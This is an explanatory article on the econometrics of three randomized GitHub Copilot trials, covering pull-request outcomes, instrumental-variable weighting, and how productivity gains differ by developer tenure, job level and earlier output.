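# Experience, tenure and adoption in the GitHub Copilot experiments of Tobias Salz and co-authors

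## The three Copilot experiments and what they measured

GitHub Copilot is an AI coding assistant that suggests code as a programmer types. In 2022 and 2023, three large companies gave randomly chosen software developers access to it before their colleagues. The economist Tobias Salz and five co-authors later used the companies' records to estimate how much more work developers completed with Copilot, and which developers gained most. In *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025), they report that developers who used the tool completed about 26% more tasks a week, and that less experienced developers adopted it more often and gained more from it. This difference matters because a tool that mostly helps newer workers could narrow the gap between them and their stronger colleagues.

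Salz is an associate professor at MIT who works on industrial organization, the economics of how firms compete and markets work. His August CV (Salz 2026) lists papers on taxis, web search and data privacy, and experiments on how radiologists work with AI. His co-authors on the Copilot experiments are Kevin Zheyuan Cui of Princeton, Mert Demirer of MIT, Leon Musolff of the Wharton School, and Sonia Jaffe and Sida Peng of Microsoft.

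The Copilot in these trials was an autocompletion tool. GitHub built it with OpenAI, trained it on public code, and opened it to the public in June 2022, about five months before ChatGPT. It worked inside the developer's code editor, where it read the surrounding code and comments and proposed the next lines, which the developer could accept or ignore. Unlike an agent, it did not carry out whole tasks by itself, so the results are more about faster typing and less searching for snippets than about delegation.

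### Who ran the trials, and who analysed them

The companies ran the experiments to decide whether and how widely to adopt Copilot. In the published appendix, Cui and colleagues write that the companies worked with Microsoft on the trials and that "we only analyzed the data". Most of the design therefore depended on business needs: how many developers could take part, how long managers would withhold Copilot from a control group, and how soon each company wanted an answer.

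Nobody registered the three experiments in advance. Peng (2024) registered them in *The Effects of Generative AI on High Skilled Work* on 7 October 2024, months after data collection had ended. The public entry lists pull requests, commits, builds, the share of successful builds, accepted suggestions and adoption as outcomes. It doesn't mention comparisons by tenure or job level, so there is no public record that the researchers planned those comparisons before seeing the results.

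Two of the six authors work for Microsoft, which owns GitHub and sells Copilot. That is a reason to treat the results with care, though others can rerun the analysis using the replication files on the journal's page for Cui and colleagues. Demirer and Salz received funding from an MIT initiative on generative AI.

*The Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, a 2024 preview of the project, covered two experiments with 1,974 developers at Microsoft and Accenture and described the results as suggestive and imprecise. The manufacturer's trial was added later, and the sample had reached 4,867 by the February 2025 draft. The introduction to that draft by Cui and colleagues said that Copilot significantly raised task completion for recent hires and junior staff but not for longer-serving and senior developers. The June 2025 introduction omits that sentence. *Management Science* then accepted the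 paper through its marketing section, and Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, cite the published article with the year 2026. The journal abstract of *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* keeps the 26% figure from the 2025 abstracts but adds a warning that "results vary across experiments".

### Three designs

Microsoft's trial was the first to start, in the first week of September 2022. It included 1,746 people, mostly in the United States, of whom 50.4% received access to Copilot. The company randomized 616 people individually and the other 1,130 by team, in teams averaging 6.2 people. Assigning whole teams keeps teammates who share code and advice in the same group. But teammates also have projects and deadlines in common, so ten people in two teams provide less statistical information than ten people assigned separately.

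Microsoft did little to encourage the treatment group to use Copilot. The group got an email that introduced it as a productivity tool and invited them to sign up, then two reminders in February 2023. The control group got no messages. The trial ended earlier than planned, in April 2023 according to the June 2025 text (the February draft has 3 May). It was cut short because word of AI coding tools had spread and developers in the control group were asking for access. Some of their teams were working on AI products. Ten people in the control group had started using Copilot before Microsoft lifted the restriction on their access.

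Accenture's trial started in the last week of July 2023 at offices in Southeast Asia and ran for the planned five months. It was small. Accenture randomized 320 developers individually and gave 61.3% of them access. It encouraged them to use Copilot much more strongly than Microsoft did. Besides the email, it offered a voluntary online training session and asked managers to encourage their teams. Cui and colleagues point out that this may have changed who took up the tool and why. A developer at Accenture might have tried Copilot to please a manager, while one at Microsoft who answered an email was more likely to expect some benefit from it.

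The largest trial took place at an unnamed Fortune 100 electronics manufacturer. It had 3,054 developers and no lasting control group. The company invited every developer to use Copilot in September or October 2023 and randomized only the week of the invitation. According to Peng, it divided 432 teams into six weekly waves, with about 16% of the teams in each. The trial compares teams already invited with teams still waiting, so the comparison ends once the last wave has access. Its estimates are therefore less precise than those from a trial of the same size that kept a control group for half a year would be.

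Accenture had also started an earlier trial in April 2023. The company laid off 19,000 employees that same month, including 42% of the participants, and abandoned the experiment. Microsoft did not log all Copilot usage, so the economists lack adoption data for the control group until October 2023. They analyse the remaining 204 developers in an appendix and exclude them from the main sample.

Adding up the starting numbers of the three main trials gives 5,120 people, more than the 4,867 in the abstract. Data cleaning accounts for the difference:

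- At Microsoft, the authors removed 208 people who were not software developers, 16 who had moved to another part of the company, and one who had adopted Copilot before the trial. That left 1,521.
- Accenture's raw file had 369 people. Dropping those without output data left the 320 mentioned above, and dropping four who had left the company brought the sample to 316.
- At the manufacturer, 24 people had used Copilot before their invitation, which left 3,030.

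Most of these exclusions look harmless. Removing people who left or changed organizations is slightly riskier, because they did so after random assignment and Copilot could in principle have influenced them. But 20 people out of several thousand cannot shift the results much.

The records continue well past the trials, to April 2024 at Microsoft, March 2024 at Accenture and February 2024 at the manufacturer. By then everyone could use Copilot, though people in the original treatment groups at Microsoft and Accenture were still more likely to have adopted it.

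The Microsoft trial is unlikely to be repeated. Heilman, Kyllo and Murphy-Hill (2026), in *GitHub Copilot and Developer Productivity*, did not randomize in their own work at the company because Copilot is now so common there that a trial would have to take it away from people. They say such a trial would disrupt people's work, drive some of them to rival tools, and measure the harm of losing an assistant instead of the benefit of gaining one.

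### Pull requests, commits and builds

All three companies managed their code through GitHub, which records each developer's activity. The main outcome is the number of pull requests per week. A pull request is a finished set of code changes, such as a new product feature, that a developer submits for review. If the reviewers approve it, the changes become part of the shared code.

Two other measures, commits and builds, track the work that leads up to a pull request. A commit is a saved change, usually much smaller than a pull request. A build is one attempt to compile the code into a program that runs, and it can succeed or fail. The manufacturer's data includes only pull requests, so all the data on commits and builds comes from Microsoft and Accenture.

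These are reasonable measures, and few other professions have any as good. Demirer argued to Walsh, in *How generative AI affects highly skilled workers*, that the daily output of managers or salespeople is much harder to measure. But a count of pull requests gives a one-line fix the same weight as a month's work. Heilman and colleagues list ways the count can rise without any real gain, such as developers splitting the same work into smaller pieces or shifting towards easier tasks. The data also leaves out work done elsewhere, such as on open-source projects. Cui and colleagues measure output per week, with no record of hours, so a developer who worked longer would look more productive.

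The number of commits depends heavily on habit, since some developers commit every few minutes and others once a day. Builds are even harder to interpret. A developer who accepts a suggestion, compiles to see whether it works, and tries again will produce more builds than one who writes correct code the first time, a possibility Cui and colleagues raise. A rise in builds could therefore reflect more progress or more trial and error.

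None of the three counts measures quality, and the researchers never saw the code. They could look at indirect signs, such as the share of reviewers who approved a pull request at Microsoft and the share of builds that succeeded at Microsoft and Accenture.

Pull requests also differ between companies. At Microsoft, most developers maintain the company's own products, and a change needs automated checks and at least one approval. Accenture's developers change clients' live systems, where errors are more serious, so each pull request goes through several stages of review and there are far fewer of them. Salz and co-authors therefore express every effect as a percentage of the control group's average before the trial. This makes the companies easier to compare, but it can make small absolute changes look large. A 10% rise means one extra pull request per developer about every 12 weeks at Microsoft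 and about every 77 weeks at Accenture.

### Why the data are so noisy

| Pull requests per developer per week | Microsoft | Accenture | Manufacturer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average before the trial, control group | 0.86 | 0.13 | 0.73 |
| Standard deviation before the trial, control group | 1.49 | 0.47 | 1.23 |
| Share of developer-weeks above zero | 37% | 13% | 34% |
| Highest raw count in one developer-week | 892 | 70 | 876 |

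A developer-week is one developer observed for one week, and a standard deviation describes how widely the counts spread around their average. In all three companies the standard deviation is larger than the average. Most weeks have no pull requests, partly because the samples include senior staff who manage more than they code. Some counts are too high to be one person's work, such as 892 pull requests in a week, and probably come from an automated process. When Cui and colleagues plot the data, they cap it at the 95th percentile, lowering any higher count to the level that 95% of developer-weeks stay within.

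Two statistical terms help explain what this does to an experiment. A standard error measures how far an estimate would typically fall from the true value by chance, given who happened to land in which group and what kind of weeks they had. If the experiment were repeated 100 times, the range within two standard errors of each estimate would contain the true value about 95 times. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if there were really no difference. Researchers commonly call a result statistically significant when the p-value is below 0.05. A larger p-value does not mean that the effect is zero. In a noisy experiment, it often means little more than that the estimate is too imprecise to settle the question.

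In a single week at Microsoft, with the 1,521 developers split evenly into two groups, a standard deviation of 1.49 pull requests would give a standard error of about 0.076 for the difference between the groups, or 9% of the average. Copilot would have to raise the treatment group's output by about 17% for the difference to be statistically significant. If only half the group used it, the users would need a gain of about 35%. Much of the difficulty comes from weeks in which developers finish no pull requests. A tool that speeds up coding by a tenth changes nothing visible in a week when the developer would have finished none anyway, so the evidence has to come from the minority of weeks with pull requests. More weeks of data reduce the standard error, but by less than their number suggests, because a developer's output tends to be similar from week to week.

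The same tools show whether randomization produced similar groups. Before the Microsoft trial, the control group averaged 0.86 pull requests and the treatment group 0.87, with a p-value of 0.88, as expected from random assignment. Before the Accenture trial, the treatment group already made more commits than the control group, 3.64 a week against 2.56, with a p-value of 0.01, which is a good reason to distrust a simple comparison of the two groups' commits after the trial began.

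### Tenure, job level and earlier output

Microsoft was the only company for which the researchers knew each developer's start date and job grade. All the comparisons by experience therefore rest on 1,521 developers at one company, less than a third of the 4,867 in the three experiments.

Tenure is the time from when Microsoft hired a developer to the start of the trial. The authors split developers at the median into short-tenure and long-tenure groups. Microsoft treats the exact median as sensitive, so the authors say only that it lies between two and four years. Tenure measures familiarity with one employer's code and routines, so a programmer with 15 years of experience who joined Microsoft in 2021 may well count as short-tenure.

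Job level is the developer's grade, which the authors divide into junior and senior. Their earliest record of it was from 1 March 2023, six months into the trial, so a few people may have been promoted during the trial before then. The groups also differed in job level, with juniors making up 61% of the treatment group and 55% of the control group (p = 0.03).

Earlier output is the number of pull requests a developer completed before the trial, again split at the median into low and high. It comes closest to a direct measure of performance, but it depends on a developer's role as well as skill. A senior engineer who spends the week on design and reviewing other people's code can fall in the low group with a struggling beginner.

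## Estimating Copilot's effect when many developers did not adopt it

Many developers did not sign up for Copilot when it was offered, at least at first. At Microsoft, 8.5% of the treatment group signed up in the first two weeks. Reminders in February 2023 raised the share to 42.5% within two weeks, but by then the trial was almost over. The control group got access in April, and its adoption rose quickly. By January 2024, 75.6% of the treatment group and 64.0% of the control group had adopted Copilot.

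Accenture's training sessions and encouragement from managers raised adoption faster. Adoption in its treatment group passed 60% within a month or two and then levelled off. The control group got access in December 2023 but was slow to use it, so in April 2024 adoption was still much higher in the treatment group (69.4%) than in the control group (24.4%). At the manufacturer, adoption climbed while the weekly invitations went out and then flattened. In all three companies, about 30% to 40% of developers never tried Copilot, although trying it took little effort. Cui and colleagues have only anecdotal evidence about the reasons.

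Adoption here means having used Copilot at least once, so someone who tried it for an afternoon and gave up counts as an adopter. In the early months at Microsoft, someone who signed up and never used it also counts, because the economists lack detailed usage data for that phase. They therefore estimate the effect of starting with Copilot, averaged over people who kept using it and people who stopped.

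### The effect of the offer

Developers who used Copilot chose to do so, so comparing them with developers who did not would mix the tool's effect with other differences between the two groups. Someone about to start a large coding project has more reason to try Copilot than someone facing a month of planning meetings, and would have completed more pull requests even without it. Medical researchers have the same problem when patients depart from their assigned treatment. *Instrumental Variables with Time-Varying Exposure* (Angrist, Ferman and colleagues, 2025) reanalyses a heart-disease trial in which many patients assigned to an invasive strategy never had the procedure, while many in the control group did. Comparing those patients by the treatment they received reintroduces the self-selection that random assignment removes.

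The safe comparison is between all developers who were offered Copilot and all who were not, whether or not they used it. This gives the intention-to-treat effect. Cui and colleagues estimate it using only the weeks before the control groups got access, which are the first 29 at Microsoft and the first 21 at Accenture. The offer raised weekly pull requests by an estimated 3.91% at Microsoft (standard error 3.83) and 9.41% at Accenture (standard error 9.65). Neither estimate is statistically distinguishable from zero. The Microsoft estimate amounts to one extra pull request per developer about every 30 weeks.

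A manager who wants to know what will happen after buying licences and sending an email might find this the most useful number. But it is a poor measure of how much Copilot helps the people who use it, because the non-users in the treatment group lower the average effect. If a tool raises its users' output by 20% and only a fifth of the group uses it, the group's average output rises by 4%.

To undo the dilution, the economists divide by the difference in adoption:

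effect of adoption = (difference in output between the groups) ÷ (difference in adoption between the groups)

This is the simplest instrumental-variable (IV) estimate. The instrument is random assignment, which shifts adoption for reasons unrelated to a developer's talent or workload. For Microsoft's first 29 weeks, the IV estimate is 22.19%. Dividing 3.91 by 22.19 gives 0.18, so adoption over those weeks averaged about 18 percentage points higher in the treatment group. That is well below the 44.2% adoption at the end of the period because many people signed up only after the February reminders. At Accenture, the same division (9.41 by 18.65) gives a gap of about 50 points.

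Dividing by the adoption gap increases the standard error by the same factor as the estimate. At Microsoft, the standard error rises from 3.83 to 22.02, and the estimate is still about one standard error from zero. For the two companies together, the early-phase IV estimate is 20.16% with a standard error of 14.37, which is not significant either.

### The regression and what it assumes

The main analysis uses the same idea in a regression with one observation per developer per week:

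y_it = βD_it + μ_i + γ_t + ε_it

Here y_it is the number of pull requests that developer i completed in week t. D_it is 0 until the developer first uses Copilot and 1 from then on. μ_i is a constant for each developer that accounts for lasting differences in skill or role, and γ_t is a constant for each week that accounts for holidays and company-wide deadlines. ε_it is the remaining variation. The coefficient β is the effect of adoption.

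Estimating this equation directly would bring back the problem of self-selection, since D_it depends on the developer's own choice. The authors instead use two-stage least squares. They first predict adoption from Z_it, which is 1 for developers in the treatment group once the trial has started and 0 otherwise. They then relate output to this predicted adoption, so the estimate uses only the part of adoption that random assignment caused.

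The result is a local average treatment effect: the average effect among developers who adopted because they got the offer and would not have done so by that week without it. Coussens and Spiess (2021), in *Improving Inference from Simple Instruments through Compliance Estimation*, set out the four standard assumptions behind this reading. Applied to Copilot, they are:

- The company assigned the offer at random.
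- The offer changed adoption.
- The offer affected output only through adoption. This is easy to believe of an email from Microsoft. It is a little less secure at Accenture, where managers were urging their teams to use a productivity tool and may have made people more conscious of their output. It would also fail if Copilot users changed the work of colleagues who had not adopted it, for example by sending them more code to review.
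- Nobody avoided Copilot because of the offer.

Even if all four assumptions hold, the people who respond to an offer may be unusual, and Cui and colleagues point out that this could bias the estimate in either direction. They may be junior developers who still read every company email and have the most to gain, which would make the estimate too high for developers in general. Or they may be people with time to answer such emails, who write little code and gain less. Cui and colleagues still think the effect on adopters is a better guide for managers than the intention-to-treat effect, because adoption has risen so fast since the trials. That is a reasonable response to the dilution caused by non-adopters, but developers who later started using Copilot unprompted may not gain as much as those whom an email persuaded in 2023.

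### Giving more weight to some weeks

The records still help to estimate Copilot's effect for about a year after Microsoft opened it to everyone, but they become less informative as the control group's adoption catches up with the treatment group's. Suppose Copilot raises users' output by 25%. In a week when the adoption gap is 40 points, the treatment group's output should be 10% higher. When the gap is 12 points, as in January 2024, it should be only 3% higher, which is harder to detect because the weekly noise is as large as before. If the two groups' adoption became equal, assignment would no longer predict adoption and the method would fail.

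The economists weight each week by the adoption gap in that week. Dropping every week after the control group got access would throw away usable data and require a decision about where to cut. Coussens and Spiess study the same idea for differences between people. They show that a trial in which an offer sways a quarter of participants would be as precise as one four times as large if researchers could identify those people in advance and study only them. For differences over time, Cui and colleagues cite a 2012 study of management practices in India by Nicholas Bloom and co-authors, which used a similar strategy.

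Weighting also changes which effect the researchers are estimating. Huntington-Klein (2020) explains in *Instruments with Heterogeneous Effects* that an ordinary IV estimate already gives more weight to cases where the instrument moves adoption more. Adding weights does this a second time and produces what Huntington-Klein calls a "super-local" average effect. A week with a 40-point gap counts about three times as much as one with a 12-point gap in an ordinary IV estimate, and about 11 times as much in the weighted version. If Copilot's effect was the same every week, weighting only improves precision, but if the effect varied, weighting moves the estimate towards the effect in weeks with large gaps.

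| Effect of adoption on weekly pull requests, % (standard error) | Microsoft | Accenture | Manufacturer | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unweighted IV | 10.53 (24.82) | 15.97 (21.26) | 54.03 (42.63) | 18.73 (15.1) |
| Weighted IV | 27.38 (12.88) | 17.94 (18.72) | 54.03 (42.63) | 26.08 (10.3) |
| Difference-in-differences | 7.63 (2.49) | 52.65 (9.46) | 1.70 (2.47) | 6.24 (1.72) |

Weighting cuts Microsoft's standard error by almost half, which would otherwise take nearly four times as much data. It also raises the Microsoft estimate from 10.53% to 27.38% and the pooled estimate from 18.73% to 26.08%. Both changes help make the results statistically significant, and neither estimate is close to significance without weighting.

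The rise in the Microsoft estimate with weighting could easily be chance. The weighted and unweighted estimates differ by 17 points, and the standard error of that difference is about 21 points if Copilot's effect was constant and the weighted estimate is the more efficient of the two. The weights come only from adoption figures, so nobody could tune them towards a preferred result on output. But the headline result still depends on the decision to weight, which the researchers did not register in advance.

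The Microsoft estimate gives the most weight to the weeks around March 2023, after the reminders and before the control group got access. In their February 2025 draft, Cui and colleagues acknowledge that if Copilot improved over time, the weighting affects which effect they measure. In that case, the Microsoft estimate would mostly reflect Copilot as it was in early 2023. It would also mostly reflect developers who had signed up a few weeks earlier, so it could miss later learning or include early enthusiasm that wore off.

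### When the control group starts late

Cui and colleagues write that the control group's later access poses "no challenge for identification", meaning that it makes the estimate noisier without biasing it. Ferman and Tecchio (2023) show in *Dynamic LATEs with a Static Instrument* that this claim requires a further assumption. Once the control group starts adopting, the comparison is partly between experienced and new users, so the IV estimate can be badly wrong if Copilot's effect depends on how long someone has used it.

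Suppose, for example, that Copilot raises new users' output by 10% and experienced users' output by 20%. In the first period, 40% of the treatment group and nobody in the control group uses it. In the second, those users are experienced, and 30% of the control group has just started. Output is now up by 8% in the treatment group (40% of 20%) and by 3% in the control group (30% of 10%). Dividing the 5-point difference in output by the 10-point difference in adoption gives an estimated effect of 50%, more than twice any user's gain. If the gain instead fell from 20% to 10% with experience, the same calculation would give −20%, even though Copilot helped every user.

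Ferman and Tecchio offer a correction for cases where the effect depends on time since adoption but not on the calendar date, and where late adopters initially gain as much as early adopters did. The correction uses the first period's estimate to add back what the control group gained, and in the example above it recovers the true 20%. Copilot was receiving updates throughout, so the condition about dates is doubtful.

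This problem probably has a limited effect on the Copilot estimates. Weighting gives little influence to the later weeks at Microsoft, when the adoption gap was small. The early-phase IV estimates of 22.19% and 18.65% mostly avoid the problem because they use only data from before the control groups got general access. They are close to the weighted estimates, but the standard errors are large, so this is only mildly reassuring.

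### The pooled 26%

The three experiments differ too much in design to go into a single regression, so the economists estimate each one separately and average the results. They give each estimate a weight of one divided by the square of its standard error, so that precise estimates count for more:

- Microsoft: 27.38%, standard error 12.88, weight 64%
- Accenture: 17.94%, standard error 18.72, weight 30%
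- Manufacturer: 54.03%, standard error 42.63, weight 6%

The weighted average is 26.08%, with a standard error of 10.3 and a 95% interval of about 6% to 46%. At Microsoft's average of 0.86 pull requests a week, that range would mean one extra pull request about every 20 weeks at the lower end and one every two and a half weeks at the upper end.

Most of the 4,867 developers in the sample contribute little to the estimate. The manufacturer accounts for 62% of the developers but only 6% of the weight, because everyone there had access within six weeks. Microsoft accounts for 31% of the developers and almost two thirds of the weight. Without Microsoft, the average estimated effect is still positive, at about 24%, but its standard error of 17 percentage points makes it too imprecise to establish an effect.

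The estimates for pull requests differ widely, but their standard errors are so large that all three companies could have had the same true effect. Builds rose by an estimated 92.40% at Accenture (standard error 26.78) and 23.19% at Microsoft (14.20). If the true effects were equal, chance would produce a gap this large only about one time in 40. The pooled effects are 38.38% for builds (12.55) and 13.55% for commits (10.0), but the effect on commits is not statistically significant.

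In Accenture's abandoned first trial, the estimated effect on pull requests is −39.18%, with a standard error of 36.78. Including this trial lowers the pooled effect to 21.34% (standard error 9.92), which is still significant, with an interval from about 2% to 41%. The trial's estimates for commits and builds are positive, so it provides little evidence that Copilot slowed developers down.

To include the trial, Cui and colleagues had to assume that nobody in the control group used Copilot before October 2023, though up to 10% of the group may have. In their online appendix, they call the resulting estimate conservative, because overstating the adoption gap shrinks an IV estimate towards zero. But this estimate is negative, so correcting the error would make it more negative.

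### A more precise estimate that is much smaller

The authors also report a difference-in-differences estimate, which compares how output changed when developers adopted Copilot with how it changed over the same weeks for developers who had not yet adopted it. This estimate uses every adoption in the data, including those unrelated to random assignment, so it is far more precise. But it also assumes that, without Copilot, adopters' output would have followed the same path as everyone else's. That assumption would fail if developers tended to adopt Copilot just as they began a big project.

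By difference-in-differences, adoption raised pull requests by 7.63% at Microsoft, 52.65% at Accenture and 1.70% at the manufacturer. The pooled figure is 6.24%, about a quarter of the weighted IV estimate. The difference-in-differences estimate is much lower than the experimental one at Microsoft and much higher at Accenture, so no single pattern in who adopts Copilot explains both gaps. The Accenture estimate also depends heavily on the model, falling to 22.54% (9.35) in a Poisson model, which treats Copilot as multiplying output instead of adding to it.

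Cui and colleagues call the experimental estimates more credible. That would be decisive for a large, clean trial at a single company, but here the experimental estimate is so imprecise that its interval just about includes 6%. Difference-in-differences also averages over everyone who adopted, while IV averages over those who adopted because of the offer, so the two methods may measure different things. A single-digit gain from Copilot in 2022 and 2023 is compatible with both estimates.

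### Code quality and time since adoption

More pull requests would be less useful if the code got worse. At Microsoft, the share of reviewers who approved a pull request rose by 9.88% after adoption (standard error 3.28), or about 6 percentage points from 60%. The other indirect measures of quality there are too noisy to show much. Comments per pull request, for instance, rose by 22.65%, with a standard error of 28.07. The share of successful builds barely changed.

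The approval result is encouraging, but Copilot may have led developers to submit smaller or simpler changes, which reviewers would approve more often even if the code were no better. Approval is also measured only for weeks when a developer submitted something.

At Accenture, the share of builds that succeeded fell by 17.40% (7.12), from about half to a little over 40%. This drop and the near-doubling of builds are consistent with more trial and error. The number of successful builds would still have risen by more than half, so developers may have found it easy to let the compiler catch mistakes.

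It is also unclear whether developers got better at using Copilot. In the difference-in-differences results, the gain in pull requests is 2.16% in the first three months after adoption (standard error 2.45) and 10.55% after that (3.35). Learning would explain this, but so would improvements to Copilot, because a developer's later months of use also come later on the calendar. The weighted IV estimates show no growth, at 32.39% in the first three months and 31.51% afterwards, but their standard errors of 18.39 and 22.17 are too large to detect an increase of eight points.

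## Adoption and gains by tenure, job level and earlier output

### Who adopted Copilot and kept using it

Newer and longer-serving developers at Microsoft differed most clearly in adoption. By April 2024, a year after Microsoft opened Copilot to the control group, 81.6% of short-tenure developers had adopted it, against 72.1% of long-tenure developers. Cui and colleagues estimate the gap at 9.4 percentage points with a standard error of 2.2, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. They link it to earlier research in which younger workers adopted new technology faster. Junior developers were also more likely to adopt Copilot than senior developers, at 79.2% against 74.4%, but this gap was about half as large, at 4.7 points (standard error 2.2). A slightly larger share of the juniors were in the treatment group, which had access for longer, and this could explain about 0.7 points of the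 gap.

The pattern was different for earlier output. Developers with low earlier output were ahead at first, but those with high earlier output overtook them soon after the control group got access and were slightly ahead at the end.

Short-tenure developers were also more likely to still be using Copilot more than a month after adopting it, perhaps because they expected more from it. Junior and senior developers did not differ in continued use. Developers with low earlier output were, if anything, less likely to continue (p = 0.085).

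Copilot's logs also record how many of its suggestions each user accepted. Short-tenure developers accepted 25.4% and long-tenure developers 24.3% (p = 0.14). Juniors accepted 25.2% and seniors 24.7% (p = 0.51). Only the difference by earlier output was statistically significant, and it was small. Developers with low earlier output accepted 25.9% and those with high earlier output 24.2% (p = 0.01).

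Developers who accept more suggestions don't necessarily gain more from them. Weaker programmers may accept more because they find more of them useful, or because they check them less carefully. InfoQ's *Study Shows AI Coding Assistant Improves Developer Productivity* (2024) quotes a developer on the forum Hacker News who found Copilot often subtly wrong in ways that a newer colleague would miss.

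### Gains among adopters

The main productivity results are weighted IV estimates. In each cell below, the first figure is for the less experienced or less productive group.

| Effect of adoption, % | Pull requests | Commits | Builds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short / long tenure | 39 / 13 (p = 0.21) | 27 / 8 (p = 0.28) | 35 / 9 (p = 0.26) |
| Junior / senior | 40 / 7 (p = 0.13) | 21 / 16 (p = 0.77) | 29 / 13 (p = 0.47) |
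| Low / high earlier output | 33 / 24 (p = 0.65) | 28 / 14 (p = 0.38) | 30 / 18 (p = 0.55) |

The first figure is larger in all nine comparisons, but none of the differences is statistically significant. The share of builds that succeeded barely changed in any group.

The nine results all point in the same direction, but they are weaker evidence than nine independent results would be. The three outcomes are measured on the same developers, and a developer who submits more pull requests will usually make more commits and builds too. If the new hires in the treatment group happened to have a busy spring, all three of their estimates would rise together. The three ways of splitting the developers also overlap, since many new hires are presumably juniors.

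The 26-point gap in pull request gains between the tenure groups has a p-value of 0.21, which implies a standard error of about 21 points and a 95% interval from about −15 to +67 points. New hires may have gained far more than their longer-serving colleagues, or slightly less. A trial would need more than twice as much data for a gap of that size to reach statistical significance.

Cui and colleagues do not state whether they calculate each group's percentage gain from that group's own earlier average or from the average for all controls. This matters most for the split by earlier output. Suppose the low group used to complete 0.3 pull requests a week and the high group 1.4. If each percentage refers to the group's own average, a 33% gain adds 0.1 pull requests a week in the low group and a 24% gain adds 0.34 in the high group. The low group would gain more in percentage terms but fall further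 behind in pull requests completed.

### Do gains fall steadily with experience?

If Copilot helps people less the longer they have worked at the company, its estimated effect should fall with each step up in tenure when developers are split into finer groups. In an appendix figure, Cui and colleagues divide the developers into quarters by tenure and by earlier output.

| Weighted IV estimate, % | Lowest quarter | Second | Third | Highest quarter |
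|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tenure: pull requests | 59 | 24 | 28 | −5 |
| Tenure: commits | 39 | 19 | 19 | −6 |
| Tenure: builds | 57 | 18 | 9 | 8 |
| Earlier output: pull requests | 15 | 53 | 31 | 18 |
| Earlier output: commits | 21 | 35 | 7 | 19 |
| Earlier output: builds | 22 | 39 | 31 | 7 |

The estimated gains broadly fall as tenure rises. For pull requests, most of the difference is between the newest quarter of developers and the longest-serving quarter, and the two middle quarters differ little.

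Estimated gains in pull requests rise and then fall with earlier output. They are smallest for the developers who had completed the fewest pull requests and largest for those in the second quarter. Cui and colleagues call the quartile results "qualitatively robust", though less precise. That describes the tenure results fairly but overstates the robustness of the results for earlier output. Each quarter has only about 380 people, so a difference between 15% and 53% could easily be noise. The lowest quarter probably also includes people whose jobs involve little coding and who therefore have little use for an autocompletion tool.

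### Why the effect of the offer turns negative

Differences between the groups are much sharper in the intention-to-treat estimates, which measure the effect of the offer over the first 29 weeks, and in the unweighted IV estimates, which cover the whole period. A p-value of 0.00 here means a value below 0.005.

| Effect on pull requests, % | Intention-to-treat | Unweighted IV |
|---|---|---|
| Short / long tenure | 15 / −5 (p = 0.00) | 31 / −18 (p = 0.00) |
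| Junior / senior | 13 / −8 (p = 0.00) | 26 / −20 (p = 0.00) |
| Low / high earlier output | 11 / −3 (p = 0.01) | 29 / −14 (p = 0.00) |

In their online appendix, Cui and colleagues describe the intention-to-treat effects as "significantly higher" for the less experienced groups. They warn that the differences may reflect how many people used Copilot and how heavily they used it, as well as how much it helped them.

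But differences in adoption cannot explain the negative estimates. If Copilot benefits the people who take up the offer, including non-users in the average brings the effect closer to zero but cannot make it negative.

Copilot might have slowed experienced developers down, for example by making them check bad suggestions. They might also have spent more time reviewing code from colleagues who used it. Or the −5% could be due to chance, given that the estimate for all of Microsoft has a standard error of 3.83.

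But none of the real effects easily explains numbers this large. If the average adoption gap of about 18 points was similar for both tenure groups, a 15% rise among all new hires offered Copilot would mean that adopters gained more than 80%. A 5% fall among long-tenure developers would mean that adopters lost more than a quarter of their output. The weighted IV estimates are gains of 39% for new hires and 13% for long-tenure developers.

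### A possible cause: one trend for both groups

The estimates may also mix Copilot's effect with ordinary changes in people's output. This is an inference from the published figures, and Cui and colleagues do not discuss it.

A developer who joined Microsoft in early 2022 would probably have completed more pull requests a year later even without Copilot, after learning the code and the company's routines. A long-serving developer might have completed fewer after moving into design or management. The regression's constant for each developer does not account for these differences in how output changes over time.

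A randomized trial can handle this by comparing new hires who got the offer with new hires who did not, and doing the same for long-serving developers. The natural growth then cancels out. Whether it does so here depends on the regression. The notes to the figures describe "a single regression for each outcome", in which the effect may differ between groups. The study's main equation has one constant per week for everybody. Splitting its effect by tenure in the most direct way gives:

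y_it = β_S D_it S_i + β_L D_it L_i + μ_i + γ_t + ε_it

Here S_i is 1 for short-tenure developers and 0 for others, and L_i is the reverse. The other terms are the same as in the main equation. Because the weekly constant γ_t is the same for both groups, they share one benchmark. In a simple before-and-after version, the intention-to-treat estimates would be:

- Short tenure: change among treated short-tenure developers − change in the whole control group
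- Long tenure: change among treated long-tenure developers − change in the whole control group

Subtracting one estimate from the other removes the control group and leaves the difference in growth between new hires and long-serving developers, all of whom were offered Copilot. Random assignment does not help separate Copilot's contribution to that difference from other causes.

Suppose the offer raised everyone's output by 5%, but without it new hires' output would have grown by 10% and long-serving developers' output would have fallen by 10%. If half the control group were new hires and half were long-serving developers, its average output would not change. The estimates would then be 15% for new hires and −5% for long-serving developers, the same as the reported figures, even though the offer helped both groups equally.

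The same problem would affect the split by earlier output, for a different reason. Some developers are in the low-output group because they had a few unusually quiet months, and their output tends to rise afterwards. Others are in the high-output group because they had an unusually busy period, and their output tends to fall. With a shared benchmark, both changes would look like effects of Copilot.

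Cui and colleagues remark that the group estimates in the unweighted IV have correlations above 0.9, which fits this explanation. If each group had its own controls, the two estimates would come from mostly different people and should be only weakly related. A shared benchmark links them because low output in the control group raises both. The link becomes very strong when the control group's adoption nearly catches up with the treatment group's, since dividing by a small adoption gap magnifies any error in the benchmark. A rough calculation with a shared trend gives a correlation of about 0.9 when adoption in the control group averages two thirds of that in the treatment group.

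The reported p-value for the 14-point gap by earlier output also suggests that the two halves of the sample shared a benchmark. With separate controls, the estimate for each half would have about twice the variance of the full-sample estimate, and the difference between the halves would have about four times that variance. The standard error of the difference would then be twice the overall 3.83 points, or about 7.7, giving a p-value of about 0.07. With a shared benchmark, the standard error would be about 5.4 points and the p-value about 0.01, which is the value reported. This is weaker evidence than the correlation, because teammates whose output rises and falls together could also make the difference look more precise.

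The weighted estimates may contain the same error. Dividing by the adoption gap magnifies differences in natural growth as well as real effects. With 40% adoption, a 10-point difference in growth would look like a 25-point difference in Copilot's effect, about the size of the gap between the tenure groups.

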